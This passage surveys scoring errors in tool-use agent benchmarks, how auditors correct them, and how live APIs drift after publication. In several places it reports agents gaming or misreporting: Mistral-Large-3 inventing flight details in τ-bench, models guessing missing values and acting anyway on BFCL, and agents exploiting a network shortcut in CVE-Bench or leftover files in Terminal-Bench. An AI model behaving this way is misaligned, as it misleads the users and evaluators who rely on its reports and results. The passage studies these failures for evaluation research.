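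Zhu and colleagues say that τ-bench overestimates performance by 38%. That figure is right for an agent that does nothing but too high for a capable one, which may have earned many of the same passes by checking the ticket and explaining why it can't give a refund. Both agents get the same score on these tasks, and a weak agent that gives up when it is confused also gets credit it hasn't earned.

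Removing the tasks would solve this, but the benchmark would no longer test whether agents can refuse. Another option is to require evidence of work, such as a lookup of the reservation. τ²-bench can already check that reference calls appear in a run. But this check would again reject correct work if an agent learned the same fact from a different tool.

### The turn that BFCL doesn't score

Half of BFCL's 800 multi-turn tasks are supposed to test whether a model notices that something is missing. In 200 of them, a user message lacks a value the model needs, and in another 200, the model temporarily lacks a function. BFCL's task definition calls for the model to ask for what it needs or give some other reply in words, without calling a tool. In October 2026, Liu and Han reported that the evaluator never checks whether the model does this.

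The evaluator compares the results of the model's calls with those of the reference calls, turn by turn. If the reference has a call on a turn and the model makes none, the task fails. On the turn with missing information, the reference has no calls, so the evaluator skips the comparison. Any call the model makes there still runs and may change the data.

For example, a user in one BFCL task asks to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the stock. BFCL's users follow a fixed script, so the user gives the symbol, AAPL, in the next message whatever the model says. GPT-5.4 asked which stock to buy, placed the order on the next turn and passed. When Liu and Han told it not to ask questions, it guessed the symbol "PROM". The simulated exchange rejected the order, so nothing changed, and GPT-5.4 passed again. Four other models guessed AAPL and bought the right shares a turn early, but they failed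 because they made no call on the next turn.

A model can also fail a task by asking the user a second question. The scripted user can't answer follow-ups, and a turn in which the model only asks a question counts as a failure if the reference has a tool call there.

BFCL's developers added a check for the skipped turn on October 31, 2024, and removed it eight days later. They explained that they would instead test whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information.

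Liu and Han were able to score the decision themselves because each of these tasks is a copy of a complete one. They compared 223 pairs in which the same request appears with and without the missing piece. In every pair, the reference call on the complete turn changes data, for instance by placing an order or writing a file. The model should act on the complete turn and hold back on the incomplete one, so

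decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete turns on which it acts + share of incomplete turns on which it holds back).

A model scores 50% if it always acts or if it never acts. Looking something up doesn't count as acting. The official scores below are for the 223 incomplete tasks.

| Model | Official score | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
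| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.7% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1% | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.0% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 ranks sixth by the official score and first by decision accuracy. Its lead in decision accuracy is small, and each model had only one attempt per task, so the order of the top six is uncertain. It is clearer that the official score doesn't track decision accuracy, since Qwen3.6-27B has the highest official score but acts on 43.5% of the incomplete turns.

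Some of those actions were reasonable. On 27 of the incomplete turns, the user also asked for something that didn't depend on the missing piece. In other cases, a model reached the right result without the missing function, for instance by copying a file and deleting the original when it couldn't move the file. Counting both kinds of action as correct raised each model's decision accuracy by three to five points, and GPT-5.4 stayed in first place.

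Liu and Han also tested GPT-5.4 with an instruction to act immediately and not to ask questions or refuse. Its official score rose by 13.5 and 16 points in the two categories with missing information, and by 23.5 points on the matching tasks with complete information. Its decision accuracy barely changed, because it acted more often whether or not it had what it needed. When a value was missing, it tried to change data anyway on 22.8% of turns, up from 11.4%. The opposite instruction, given to Gemma-4-31B, raised decision accuracy by 4.5 points but lowered the official score in three of the four categories.

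Part of GPT-5.4's gain was a real improvement. In about 55% of the 83 tasks that went from fail to pass, it had previously stopped working on a later turn, after the user had supplied the missing information, but it continued under the new instruction. Still, a developer could raise a model's BFCL score by discouraging questions, and the evaluator wouldn't penalize the extra guesses.

### LLM judges and state checks

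An LLM judge can recognize that "15 June" and "15th June" are the same date, so it avoids many of the failures that strict matching causes. But LiveMCPBench, which uses a judge, had the highest error rate in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues. By default, a model writes a new list of key points for each task every time someone runs the evaluation, and the judge grades the agent against that list. The same work can therefore be graded against different criteria each time, which is one reason the benchmark's scores vary so much between repeated runs.

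MCP-Atlas also uses a judge, but its criteria are fixed in advance, and its error rate was less than half as high. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to credit the fixed criteria alone, but *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) provides some evidence that fixed criteria help. Its judge graded agents on fixed subgoals, and a majority vote over several attempts decided each verdict. The judge's agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.84 and 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are somewhat inflated because cases the human graders found ambiguous counted as agreement.

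*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on tool calls more systematically. Six judges rated the calls of five models on 3,808 synthetic tasks for tool choice, argument structure, call order and how much of the request the calls covered. The paper then compared these ratings with scores from a fixed program that had the reference calls.

Without the reference, using a larger judge helped little on the vaguest requests. For any one model's calls, the six judges' alignment with the program differed by less than five points. Verma and colleagues put the common range at 77–82%. Their individual results run from 69% to almost 85%, depending on which model made the calls, while guessing would give about 50%.

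Showing the judge the reference calls didn't always help. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5. Verma and colleagues think these judges followed the reference too closely and marked down equivalent sequences. But Gemini's alignment on the harder requests was exactly the same with reference calls from an unrelated task as with the right ones. If Gemini had been following the reference too closely, the wrong calls should have lowered its alignment more, so perhaps any reference in the prompt makes it stricter.

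The program they used as a reference also has weaknesses. It compares sequences position by position, so it penalizes even harmless changes in order. It checks the names of arguments but not their values, so an order for 1,500 shares instead of 150 would get full marks. LLM judges may also miss wrong values. Agarwal and colleagues tried using a strong LLM to label calls but gave up, partly because it often accepted calls with slightly wrong values.

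Tool-Veritas, the benchmark from Vaghasiya and colleagues, combines the two methods. After each turn, short functions check the data for specific outcomes, such as a new file or calendar event. An LLM judge then assesses only what the data can't show, such as whether the agent explained itself clearly. If any required check fails, the task fails regardless of the judge's assessment.

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran six models on 70 tasks and had experts review the 420 verdicts. The experts agreed with 401 of them (95.5%), and all 19 errors were false negatives. The state checks decided nearly all the verdicts, since only two of the 348 runs that passed them went on to fail. The result is therefore good evidence for the state checks but provides little evidence about the restricted judge.

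Even this error rate can change how two models compare. Tool-Veritas passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66 tasks and MiniMax-M3 on 62, while the experts passed each model on 66.

The 95.5% also comes from the team's own tasks, and only one of the six models, Kimi-K2.6, was in the audit. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't allow a controlled comparison with other benchmarks. Their own tasks may be easier to score. A fairer test would apply both kinds of evaluator to the same runs.

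State checks also work only if the tools change the data as they should. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark in which a tool returns a message that each change was executed, although by design no record ever changes. The grader counts that message as proof. The benchmark's success rate therefore measures whether the agent sent the right request, and a check of the records would fail every run.

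### Are scores mostly too low?

Audits tend to find more false negatives than false positives, partly because of which runs they review. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 runs from five benchmarks for agents that operate a computer's screen. The benchmarks had scored all 150 as failures, so the review could only have found false negatives.

The evidence from tool-use benchmarks is better balanced because the comparison of BFCL checkers and the τ²-bench audit both covered passes as well as failures. They suggest that scores were too low by about 2.6 and 4.5 points respectively. However, each figure is for a single model, and both studies measured only whether the agent had made the right calls or achieved what the user wanted.

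Cao and colleagues applied a stricter standard to runs that τ-bench had passed. They used GPT-5 to check whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the user's wishes and answered every question. Between 27% and 78% of the passes, depending on the model and domain, failed at least one check. Mistral-Large-3, for instance, invented flight details and miscalculated refunds.

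| Domain | Model | Official success rate | After the extra checks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% |
| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |

Cao and colleagues read all 131 passing airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged for policy violations and confirmed about 95% of the flags. They didn't do the same for the passing runs it hadn't flagged, so there may be more violations. However, their standard treats a small misstatement of the policy as seriously as a forbidden refund. Some violations may also come from tasks with wrong reference answers, which an agent can pass only by breaking the rules.

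Whether scores are too low therefore depends on what counts as success. If the agent only has to reach the right result, the limited evidence suggests that BFCL's single-turn tasks and τ²-bench's retail tasks understate performance by a few points. If it must also follow the rules and tell the customer the truth, τ-bench overstated all three models' performance by at least 16 points. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct this, because in retail Mistral-Large-3 was seven points ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking before the extra checks and 11 points behind afterward.

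## How errors are found and corrected

An auditor's correction to a benchmark can also be wrong, so the best reason to accept it is evidence that other people can check. For example, anyone with the shop's policy and product list can confirm that a τ-bench customer shouldn't be allowed to exchange an item for the same item. The right outcome is harder to settle when a passenger claims that a telephone agent has already approved a cancellation.

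*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) gives most weight to cases where a benchmark's maintainers fixed a problem without having seen the audit. Confirmation by an audit team's own reviewers is weaker evidence.

### What reviewers can establish

In expert adjudication, specialists read the full record of a run, decide whether it succeeded, and settle disagreements among themselves. They can notice mistakes that a comparison with the reference answer would miss. But they produce one label per run, which doesn't show how close the decision was.

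Agreement between annotators measures how often reviewers reach the same verdict when they work separately. The raw percentage can mislead when most runs pass. If two reviewers each pass 90% of runs at random, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here both kinds of agreement are 82%, so kappa is 0.

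A high kappa shows that the reviewers apply a standard consistently, but the standard may be wrong. Reviewers who misread the policy in the same way will agree on the wrong verdict.

In the 496-run audit, Vaghasiya and colleagues resolved disagreements among the annotators through adjudication. They don't report how often the annotators disagreed, so readers can't tell how many of the 92 overturned verdicts were hard to decide.

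### Reviewing only the failures

Reviewing only the failed runs misses runs wrongly scored as passes, so the corrections can only raise a score or leave it unchanged. The reason to limit a review this way is that reading every run takes a lot of work, and failures seem the obvious place to look for scoring errors.

Suppose an evaluator scores 100 runs by an agent. It passes 60 runs, including 6 by mistake, and fails 40, including 8 by mistake. The agent actually succeeded in 54 + 8, or 62, runs. A reviewer who reads only the failures adds 8 to the official 60 and reports 68. That is six points too high, while the official score was only two points too low.

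Correcting every wrong failure without checking the passes leaves the score too high by the number of wrong passes. This brings the score closer to the truth only if there are more than twice as many wrong failures as wrong passes. The τ²-bench audit just meets this condition, with eight wrong failures and three wrong passes. Reviewing only the failures would have reduced the error from five runs to three.

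Reading all the failures and a random sample of the passes is less work than reading everything. If a reviewer reads 20 of 60 passes and finds two wrong, the estimate for all 60 is six. Estimates from small samples are imprecise, though. If six of the 60 passes were wrong, a sample of 20 would miss all six about 8% of the time. Zhu and colleagues recommend sampling, with an estimate of the uncertainty, when resources are limited.

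### The Forethought corrections

*Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez et al., 2026) presents a system in which five small models and a set of coded checks produce a plan for the main model to follow. It reports both official and hand-corrected scores on BFCL V4's basic multi-turn tasks. For the corrections, three annotators read only the failed runs.

The annotators overturned a failure if the run reached the same state as the reference by another valid route, differed only in formatting, or did necessary setup that the reference left out. They upheld a failure if the run took unrequested actions with real side effects. In one task, a user asks for a flight from Los Angeles to New York. The reference already contains the airport codes and doesn't log in. The system looked up the codes and logged in before booking, and BFCL marked it wrong.

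In a less convincing example, the system checked its login status before posting a tweet, and Bhat and colleagues blame the failure on this extra call. But according to Agarwal and colleagues, BFCL's multi-turn scoring never compares intermediate calls, so a read-only status check shouldn't cause a run to fail. The run probably failed because of another difference, perhaps in the wording of the tweet.

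The table shows the official and corrected scores for the five models that the team tested both alone and with Forethought. The shares of overturned failures can be calculated from these scores.

| Model | Score alone | Failures overturned | Score with Forethought | Failures overturned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 | 29% | 73.0 → 91.5 | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 70.0 → 75.0 | 17% | 70.5 → 89.0 | 63% |
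| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 → 69.5 | 22% | 64.0 → 90.0 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.5 → 61.5 | 28% | 70.5 → 87.5 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.5 → 56.0 | 28% | 67.0 → 85.5 | 56% |

The annotators overturned more than half of the failures of Forethought, the team's own system, but less than a third of the failures of the same models without it. Forethought may make more of the harmless extra calls that BFCL penalizes, and the annotators may also have been more generous to it. Bhat and colleagues don't claim that the annotators were independent of the system's development, and nobody has independently audited the new labels. But the annotators also overturned 58% of Kimi-K2.6's failures when it used GEPA, a rival method that optimizes prompts, so favoritism is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

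The corrections also changed the ranking. Haiku with Forethought trailed Claude Opus 4.7 alone by 4 points on the official scores and led it by 6 on the corrected ones. Bhat and colleagues treat the official scores as primary, which is right given how they made the corrections.

The Forethought paper puts its review at about 89 annotator-hours, the same total that Vaghasiya and colleagues give for the 496-run audit. The two papers also share three authors. But as described, the review and the audit can't be the same work. The audit covered passes as well as failures, and its BFCL runs came from MiniMax-M2.7, which isn't in the Forethought results. The audit's 496 runs also account for the full 89 hours.

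Forethought tested 20 combinations of model and method on BFCL V4, with about 1,740 failed runs in total. If annotators spent a separate 89 hours reviewing these failures, they had about three minutes for each. Either Bhat and colleagues reused the 89-hour figure from the audit, or their annotators worked much faster the second time.

### Automated auditing

Wang and colleagues use a language model to look for faults in the benchmark tasks, rather than to check the verdict on each run. Their tool is called Auto Benchmark Audit.

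An agent downloads the benchmark's code and data, then writes a script that sorts the files into a standard record for each task. The record points to the instruction, the reference answer, the tests and the environment. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the main study, opens each task in a fresh session and compares the instruction with what the evaluator requires. Under its guidelines, it must imagine giving the instruction alone to five competent developers. The task has a fault if most of them would produce a solution that the evaluator rejects, but a clear task is not faulty just because it is hard.

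For each fault, the agent records whether it lies in the instruction, the environment or the evaluation, how severe it is, which files show it, and how to fix it. An expert could work around a minor fault with some effort, but expertise can't overcome a major one. In static mode, the agent sees only the task's files, while in trajectory mode it also reads recorded runs and their test results.

Static mode found major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and in 20.6% of those in the agent and tool-use group. In Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many different tools, it found major faults in 44 of 108 tasks and only minor ones in another 47. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, it found no major faults in the 114 tasks and minor ones in only five. Wang and colleagues didn't audit the airline and retail tasks, so their results can't be compared directly with the human reviews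 of τ-bench.

Precision is the share of findings that are correct. Human reviewers checked 56 major findings from static mode and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partly correct ones. For minor findings, the figures were 63% and 83%. Precision was higher in trajectory mode, where reviewers fully confirmed 92% of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Since about a quarter of the major findings from static mode weren't fully correct, a person should check each finding before changing a task.

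Recall, the share of real faults that an auditor finds, is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of them. Wang and colleagues measured it against fixes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed independently. Using Opus 4.6 in trajectory mode, the tool found 14 of the 21 faults that the fixes addressed, or 17 counting partial matches. The faults it missed included leftover files that let agents cheat.

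The two modes often disagree. On average, static mode also rated as major only 53% of the major faults from trajectory mode.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some models' ranks. As with the τ-bench tasks, part of the rise may come from removing hard but sound tasks. This risk is greater in trajectory mode, because the auditor can see which runs failed. Wang and colleagues found that trajectory mode also flagged tasks that agents had passed, and that on most benchmarks it did so about as often as static mode or more often. The auditor is therefore unlikely to be flagging tasks just because agents failed them, but the flagged tasks may still be harder than average. A better test would remove equally hard tasks that the auditor had not flagged and check whether the ranks changed as much.

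An audit costs about $0.60 per task, or $300 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. At that price, a benchmark's makers could run an audit before every release and spend their own time checking its findings.

### A model flags and a person decides

Agarwal and colleagues divided the work of correcting ConFETTI in a similar way. They gave GPT-5 each conversation with the available functions and the reference call. GPT-5 flagged calls as wrong and proposed a correction with an explanation for each. A human reviewer could then accept the correction, decline it, or skip the entry and edit it by hand. Skipped and edited entries went through a second round of review.

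The reviewer saves time by reading only the flagged entries, but a wrong label stays if GPT-5 agrees with it. The number of remaining errors is unknown, though reviewing a random sample of unflagged entries would have given an estimate. Agarwal and colleagues also don't report how many proposals the reviewer declined, so the precision of this method can't be compared with Auto Benchmark Audit's.

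The procedure could favor models that resemble GPT-5, since they may share its mistakes. The results show no obvious sign of this. Six of the eight models tested came from the GPT-5 family, but Qwen-3.5-9B had the highest score on the ConFETTI test entries.

Agarwal and colleagues plan to release their corrections so that others can accept or reject each one. This matters most for disputed labels, where a benchmark user may prefer the original.

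### How audits fail

In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the bugs in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. They altered the questions and measured how two small models' scores changed. Reformatting a question should not change a model's score, but on some benchmarks an edit that reverses the correct answer should change it. The audit didn't involve tool use, but similar bugs could affect the code behind any audit.

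On two benchmarks, one type of edit never reached the models because the code stored it in a field that the scoring program didn't read. The prompts stayed the same, so the scores looked stable. In another case, the program that extracted answers recognized only 44% of one model's replies and counted the rest as wrong.

A third bug reversed the meaning of scores on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. The code treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so one model that almost always preferred the stereotype scored 99%, which looked like excellent fairness.

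Li and colleagues also found errors in their own statistics and interpretation. They had resampled the original and edited questions separately, which broke the link between each pair and made the error bars unreliable. On BBQ, a test of social bias, one model's score didn't change when the demographic group in a question changed. Under their measure, this counted as a sign of a bad benchmark, but a fair model would behave the same way.

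Li and colleagues introduced one bug while fixing another. A new scoring program searched the model's 50 most likely next words for "toxic" and "non-toxic" to get their probabilities. Often neither word was in the list, so the program defaulted to the more common answer. They noticed the bug only when they inspected the probabilities for individual questions.

The tool-use evaluation by Agarwal and colleagues had a comparable problem. Their new code for rebuilding the file system in BFCL's long-context tasks added some files twice, so every model failed 98 of 745 records before making a single call. The evaluation counted these records as questions that no model could answer.

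Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a log of each bug, including how they found it, how it changed the results, and whether a repair introduced it. They also propose six checks that a result should pass before anyone treats it as confirmed. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six, because two of the checks were still only proposals.

### Choosing a repair

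Once reviewers agree that a task is faulty, its maintainers can repair it in several ways.

| Repair | When it fits | Effect on difficulty | Old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the answer | The request has one right outcome | The request stays the same, but correct runs can now pass | Re-grade stored rollouts |
| Accept several answers | Several outcomes are right | The task is easier to pass | Re-grade stored rollouts |
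| Rewrite the instruction | The agent lacks a necessary detail | The task usually becomes easier | Run the models again |
| Drop the task | Nobody can agree on a fix | The average depends on which tasks remain | Recalculate from per-task results |

Correcting a task's reference answer or accepting several answers doesn't change what the agent sees. Maintainers who kept the rollouts can therefore score them again with the new evaluator and compare old and new models on the same terms. This works only if they saved the final data as well as the conversation, or can replay the tool calls.

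When a request leaves a choice open, the right fix is to accept several answers, because this keeps the request as a real user might make it. But maintainers have to define the accepted answers carefully so that wrong values don't pass too.

Rewriting the instruction can remove part of what the task was testing. Adding "2023" to a ConFETTI request makes the date clear, but users rarely give the year when they book a December flight. To test whether a model can work out the year, it would be better to give the model the current date and leave the request unchanged. Old rollouts can't be reused after a rewrite because the models answered a different request.

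Dropping tasks, as Princeton did with the airline set, can make a benchmark easier. If maintainers have per-task results, they can at least recalculate every old score on the remaining tasks.

After any repair, maintainers should give the benchmark a new version number and publish some models' scores on both versions. Otherwise, readers may mistake score changes caused by the repair for improvements in the models.

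### Catching errors before release

Several steps in Zhu and colleagues' checklist would catch many of these errors before release. The checklist calls for checks of the reference answers and the setup, and for an automatic solver that completes each task in the real environment. The evaluator should mark the solver's work as correct.

A solver restricted to the agent's tools would have exposed the WorkBench tasks in which the search function returned too few results. But a solver that only replays the reference calls can't detect a wrong reference answer. In the τ-bench task whose reference answer exchanges an item for itself, such a solver would make the same wrong exchange and pass. To catch this kind of error, someone has to write the solution from the request and policy without seeing the reference.

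The checklist also calls for inspecting outliers in pilot runs. If agents always fail an easy task, the task may be impossible. If they succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

Zhu and colleagues found such a shortcut in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. One attack required the agent to make a website contact a forbidden server. In trial runs, agents passed this test every time because they could reach the server directly from the same network. Blocking that route lowered their success rate by 10%. A reviewer who looked only at failures would have missed the shortcut. Running an agent that does nothing would have revealed the τ-bench tasks that can be passed without taking any action.

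For tasks that change data, benchmark makers following the checklist would include every final state that a successful agent could reach. This would help with requests that leave small choices open, such as the number of free bags.

Some errors will remain, and Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark developers to document them and estimate their effect on scores. They assessed ten benchmarks and found no acknowledgement of weaknesses in design or implementation in eight of them.

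## Live tools that change after publication

API drift is change over time in a live tool's availability, interface, behavior or data. Unlike an annotation error, which is present at publication, drift later makes a correct reference answer wrong or a solvable task impossible.

### Four forms of drift

A service can shut down or start to require new authorization. When Guo and colleagues called ToolBench's APIs for their 2024 study, 1,058 of them rejected the access key that ToolBench gives its users. No agent can complete a task that needs one of these APIs unless another tool offers the same information.

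A tool's interface can change while the tool still does the same job. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) reviewed 11 changelog entries from Notion, a note-taking service, and Stripe, a payment service. Six resembled edits to examples or parameters, and three added or merged neighboring tools. Such changes outdate the benchmark's stored tool descriptions and any reference call that uses an old parameter name. AST matching would then reject a call that follows the current documentation.

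Changes in behavior are harder to notice because the old call still works. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. A `create_repository` call that contains only a name makes a public repository in version 1.3.0 and a private one in version 1.4.0. An evaluator that matches calls would pass this call under both versions, but one that matches states would fail it under one of them, because the reference call no longer produces the stored target state.

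The data can also change while the tool stays the same, as with a stock price or a weather forecast. In *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on 121 MCP servers, 88% of the tasks read live data. Reference answers that contain stored facts go out of date when the data changes, so an agent that correctly reports today's price fails if the reference answer has the price from the day someone wrote the task.

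A temporary outage or a rate limit can look like drift in a log. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a vendor that responds to overly frequent requests with error code 400, which normally means that the request is invalid. A tester could easily mistake this rate limit for a change in the interface. Repeating the call after a pause helps tell the two apart, since an invalid request fails every time.

### The ToolBench case

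*ToolLLM* (2023), the paper that introduced the ToolBench benchmark, describes testing each API and dropping those that didn't work, responded slowly or returned poor results, so that the benchmark would start with working tools.

Months later, Guo and colleagues reran four combinations of model and method on one group of 200 tasks, with the original settings. The methods were chain of thought (CoT), which follows a single line of calls, and depth-first search (DFS), which lets the model go back and try another. ToolLLaMA, a model trained on ToolBench data, fell from a published 57.0% to 34.0% with DFS and from 25.0% to 15.0% with CoT. GPT-3.5 hardly changed with DFS, going from 54.5% to 53.2%. It also fell with CoT, but the size of the drop is unclear because the paper lists scores of 41.5% and 35.2%, a relative drop of 15%, but prints the drop as 32.5%.

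Guo and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo write test calls for ToolBench's APIs and sorted the 16,464 results by keywords in the responses.

| Result | Calls | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Parsing error | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| Could not connect | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Not authorized | 1,058 | 6.4% |
| Parameter error | 591 | 3.6% |
| Not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Other | 248 | 1.5% |

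Only 44.4% of the ToolBench calls succeeded. Some of the failures were parsing errors caused by faulty processing of ToolBench's own copy of the documentation, which Guo and colleagues repaired. Without these errors, about 30% of the calls failed. Mo and colleagues, who made LiveMCPBench, therefore overstate the drift when they attribute all 55.6% that failed to APIs that are no longer available.

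Some of those failures may not be due to drift either. The connection errors include timeouts and rate limits, and GPT-4 Turbo may have caused some of the parameter errors by writing bad calls. Nobody ran the same scan when ToolBench came out, so we don't know how many of the calls would have failed then.

Guo and colleagues tested how broken tools affect scores by disabling 0%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tools that still worked. Calls to a disabled tool returned a message that the API had provided no useful information. Pass rates dropped considerably as more tools were disabled.

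In a repeat of the test using StableToolBench's stored and simulated responses, GPT-4 with DFS scored 69.7% with no tools disabled and 69.9% with half of them disabled. The responses therefore kept scores steady through outages, but this doesn't show that they are accurate.

### A pass rate that rewarded broken tools

The published scores could not be reproduced partly because of how ToolBench defined a pass. Tool failures can't fully explain the problem, since GPT-3.5 with DFS had the same tasks and tools as ToolLLaMA but lost only 1.3 points.

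The evaluator, a version of GPT-3.5, judged both whether the task was solvable and whether the answer solved it. Under the rules in *ToolLLM*, an agent could pass a solvable task by trying all the APIs, getting nothing useful and giving up. It could pass an unsolvable task by giving up or refusing, but not by inventing an answer. Guo and colleagues describe an even looser rule in the version they reran, which passed any answer to an unsolvable task.

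The rule is reasonably meant to avoid blaming a model for a dead service, but it gives the same credit for finding that the tools don't work as for finding an answer. An outage can therefore raise one model's score and lower another's. If a weather API shuts down, a model that could never have interpreted its forecasts can pass by trying everything and giving up. A better model that would have answered correctly gets no extra credit, and it fails if it gives up after only a few calls.

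The effect is visible when Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with both methods on the same 200 tasks. These are the results of the first run of each:

| | CoT | DFS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks judged unsolvable | 23 | 68 |
| Answers judged to solve the task | 19 | 17 |
| Pass rate | 33.0% | 50.5% |

DFS solved two fewer tasks but scored 17.5 points higher, because the evaluator classified 45 more tasks as unsolvable. The tasks and tools were identical, so the number of unsolvable tasks shouldn't have depended on the method. Human annotators checked a sample and found that GPT-3.5 judged solvability correctly only 65% of the time.

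Each method also had two more runs. CoT's pass rate ranged from 31.5% to 37.5% and DFS's from 46.5% to 55.0%. ToolLLaMA's 23-point drop with DFS is much larger than the spread of either range, so something more than ordinary variation probably caused it. The tools, the evaluator or both could have been responsible.

For StableToolBench, Guo and colleagues decided in advance which tasks were solvable. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 whether each request contained valid and sufficient information and whether the listed tools were enough. They kept a task if "more than two" of the models called it solvable, which taken literally means all three. This left 765 of the 1,100 tasks. The new pass rate depends only on whether the answer solves the task.

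Most of the 335 discarded tasks were probably flawed from the start, because the models judged the request and the list of tools, not whether the tools still worked. The number discarded therefore doesn't measure drift. The models were also right only 71% to 82% of the time on the human-checked sample, so some of the remaining 765 tasks may be unsolvable.

### Recorded responses

A benchmark can avoid drift by recording each tool's responses and replaying them later. StableToolBench caches each response under a key that combines the API category, tool, API name and arguments.

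Before saving a record, the software checks it for keywords that suggest an error, such as "timed out", "unauthorized" or "404". This filter removed about half of the collected records. Guo and colleagues kept some records with less common error messages, because real APIs return errors too. But the filter could also discard a valid response about a flight connection or an out-of-stock item, because its keywords include "connection" and "not available".

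A cache's coverage depends on which calls agents have already made. About 97% of calls had a stored response for four methods whose earlier runs had helped fill the cache, compared with between 76% and 91% for newer GPT models. When the cache held only the records from ToolBench's training and test data, coverage was below 12% in every case.

Guo and colleagues also tested an earlier cache, which had 91.6% of the final records but covered only about 35% of the calls. The last 8.4% of records therefore accounted for most of the hits. Those records probably came from recent runs of the same or similar models, so the final cache's high hit rates may not hold for a model that works differently.

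Caching works better when a task leaves little choice. In *SilentProbe*'s agent experiments, models made 815 tool calls, but only 44 were distinct because the models kept choosing the same arguments.

A valid call may not be in the cache. If the cache contains a hotel search for "New York" and the agent searches for "New York City", an exact-match lookup finds nothing. StableToolBench then falls back on the real API or its simulator. Kamiński and colleagues allow small differences in arguments, but their system returns an error if no recorded call is close enough. An agent that solves the task correctly with calls unlike any in the reference run will therefore fail.

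Kamiński and colleagues accept this drawback because live scoring would make a model's result depend on the test date. Human reviewers agreed with 74% of the evaluator's verdicts on one model's runs. They agreed with about 95% of its pass verdicts, so most of the disputed verdicts were fail verdicts. Missing records may explain some of these, but the paper doesn't say how many.

A simple cache also can't represent the effects of earlier actions. StableToolBench's cache key doesn't include what the agent did before. If an agent looks up an order, cancels it and looks it up again, the cache returns the same response to both lookups, so the order still appears active.

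As a live service changes, a cache of its responses becomes outdated. The cached records may also come from different dates. StableToolBench combined the call histories released with ToolBench and responses collected up to February 12, 2024, so an agent comparing two prices may get figures recorded months apart. Saved tool descriptions also become outdated. If the service renames a parameter, a call that follows the saved description works with the cache but fails on the real service.

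### How quickly MCP tools change

Mo and colleagues argue that MCP is more stable than ordinary web APIs because people can install and maintain its servers like software packages. This helps with servers that run on the tester's own machine, but many MCP servers run remotely or depend on outside services.

Remote servers often fail. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested servers from 1,869 code repositories every week. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. More than a quarter already didn't work in the first week, so a benchmark that chose only working servers might lose fewer of them.

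Liu and colleagues also examined 9,273 past versions of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed or replaced another 22.1%. These percentages cover each server's whole history, so they aren't yearly rates.

Studies have found slower change in the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. Among servers with enough observations, three quarters did not change in 89 days, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

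*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that, of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% changed their description, software packages or web address between versions. This is much higher than Bharti's figure, but the servers that changed make up about 21% of all 21,643 in the registry, which is close to Bharti's result.

Neither study measured the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. A server can rename every parameter without changing its registry entry, and a rewritten server description doesn't mean that any tool has changed.

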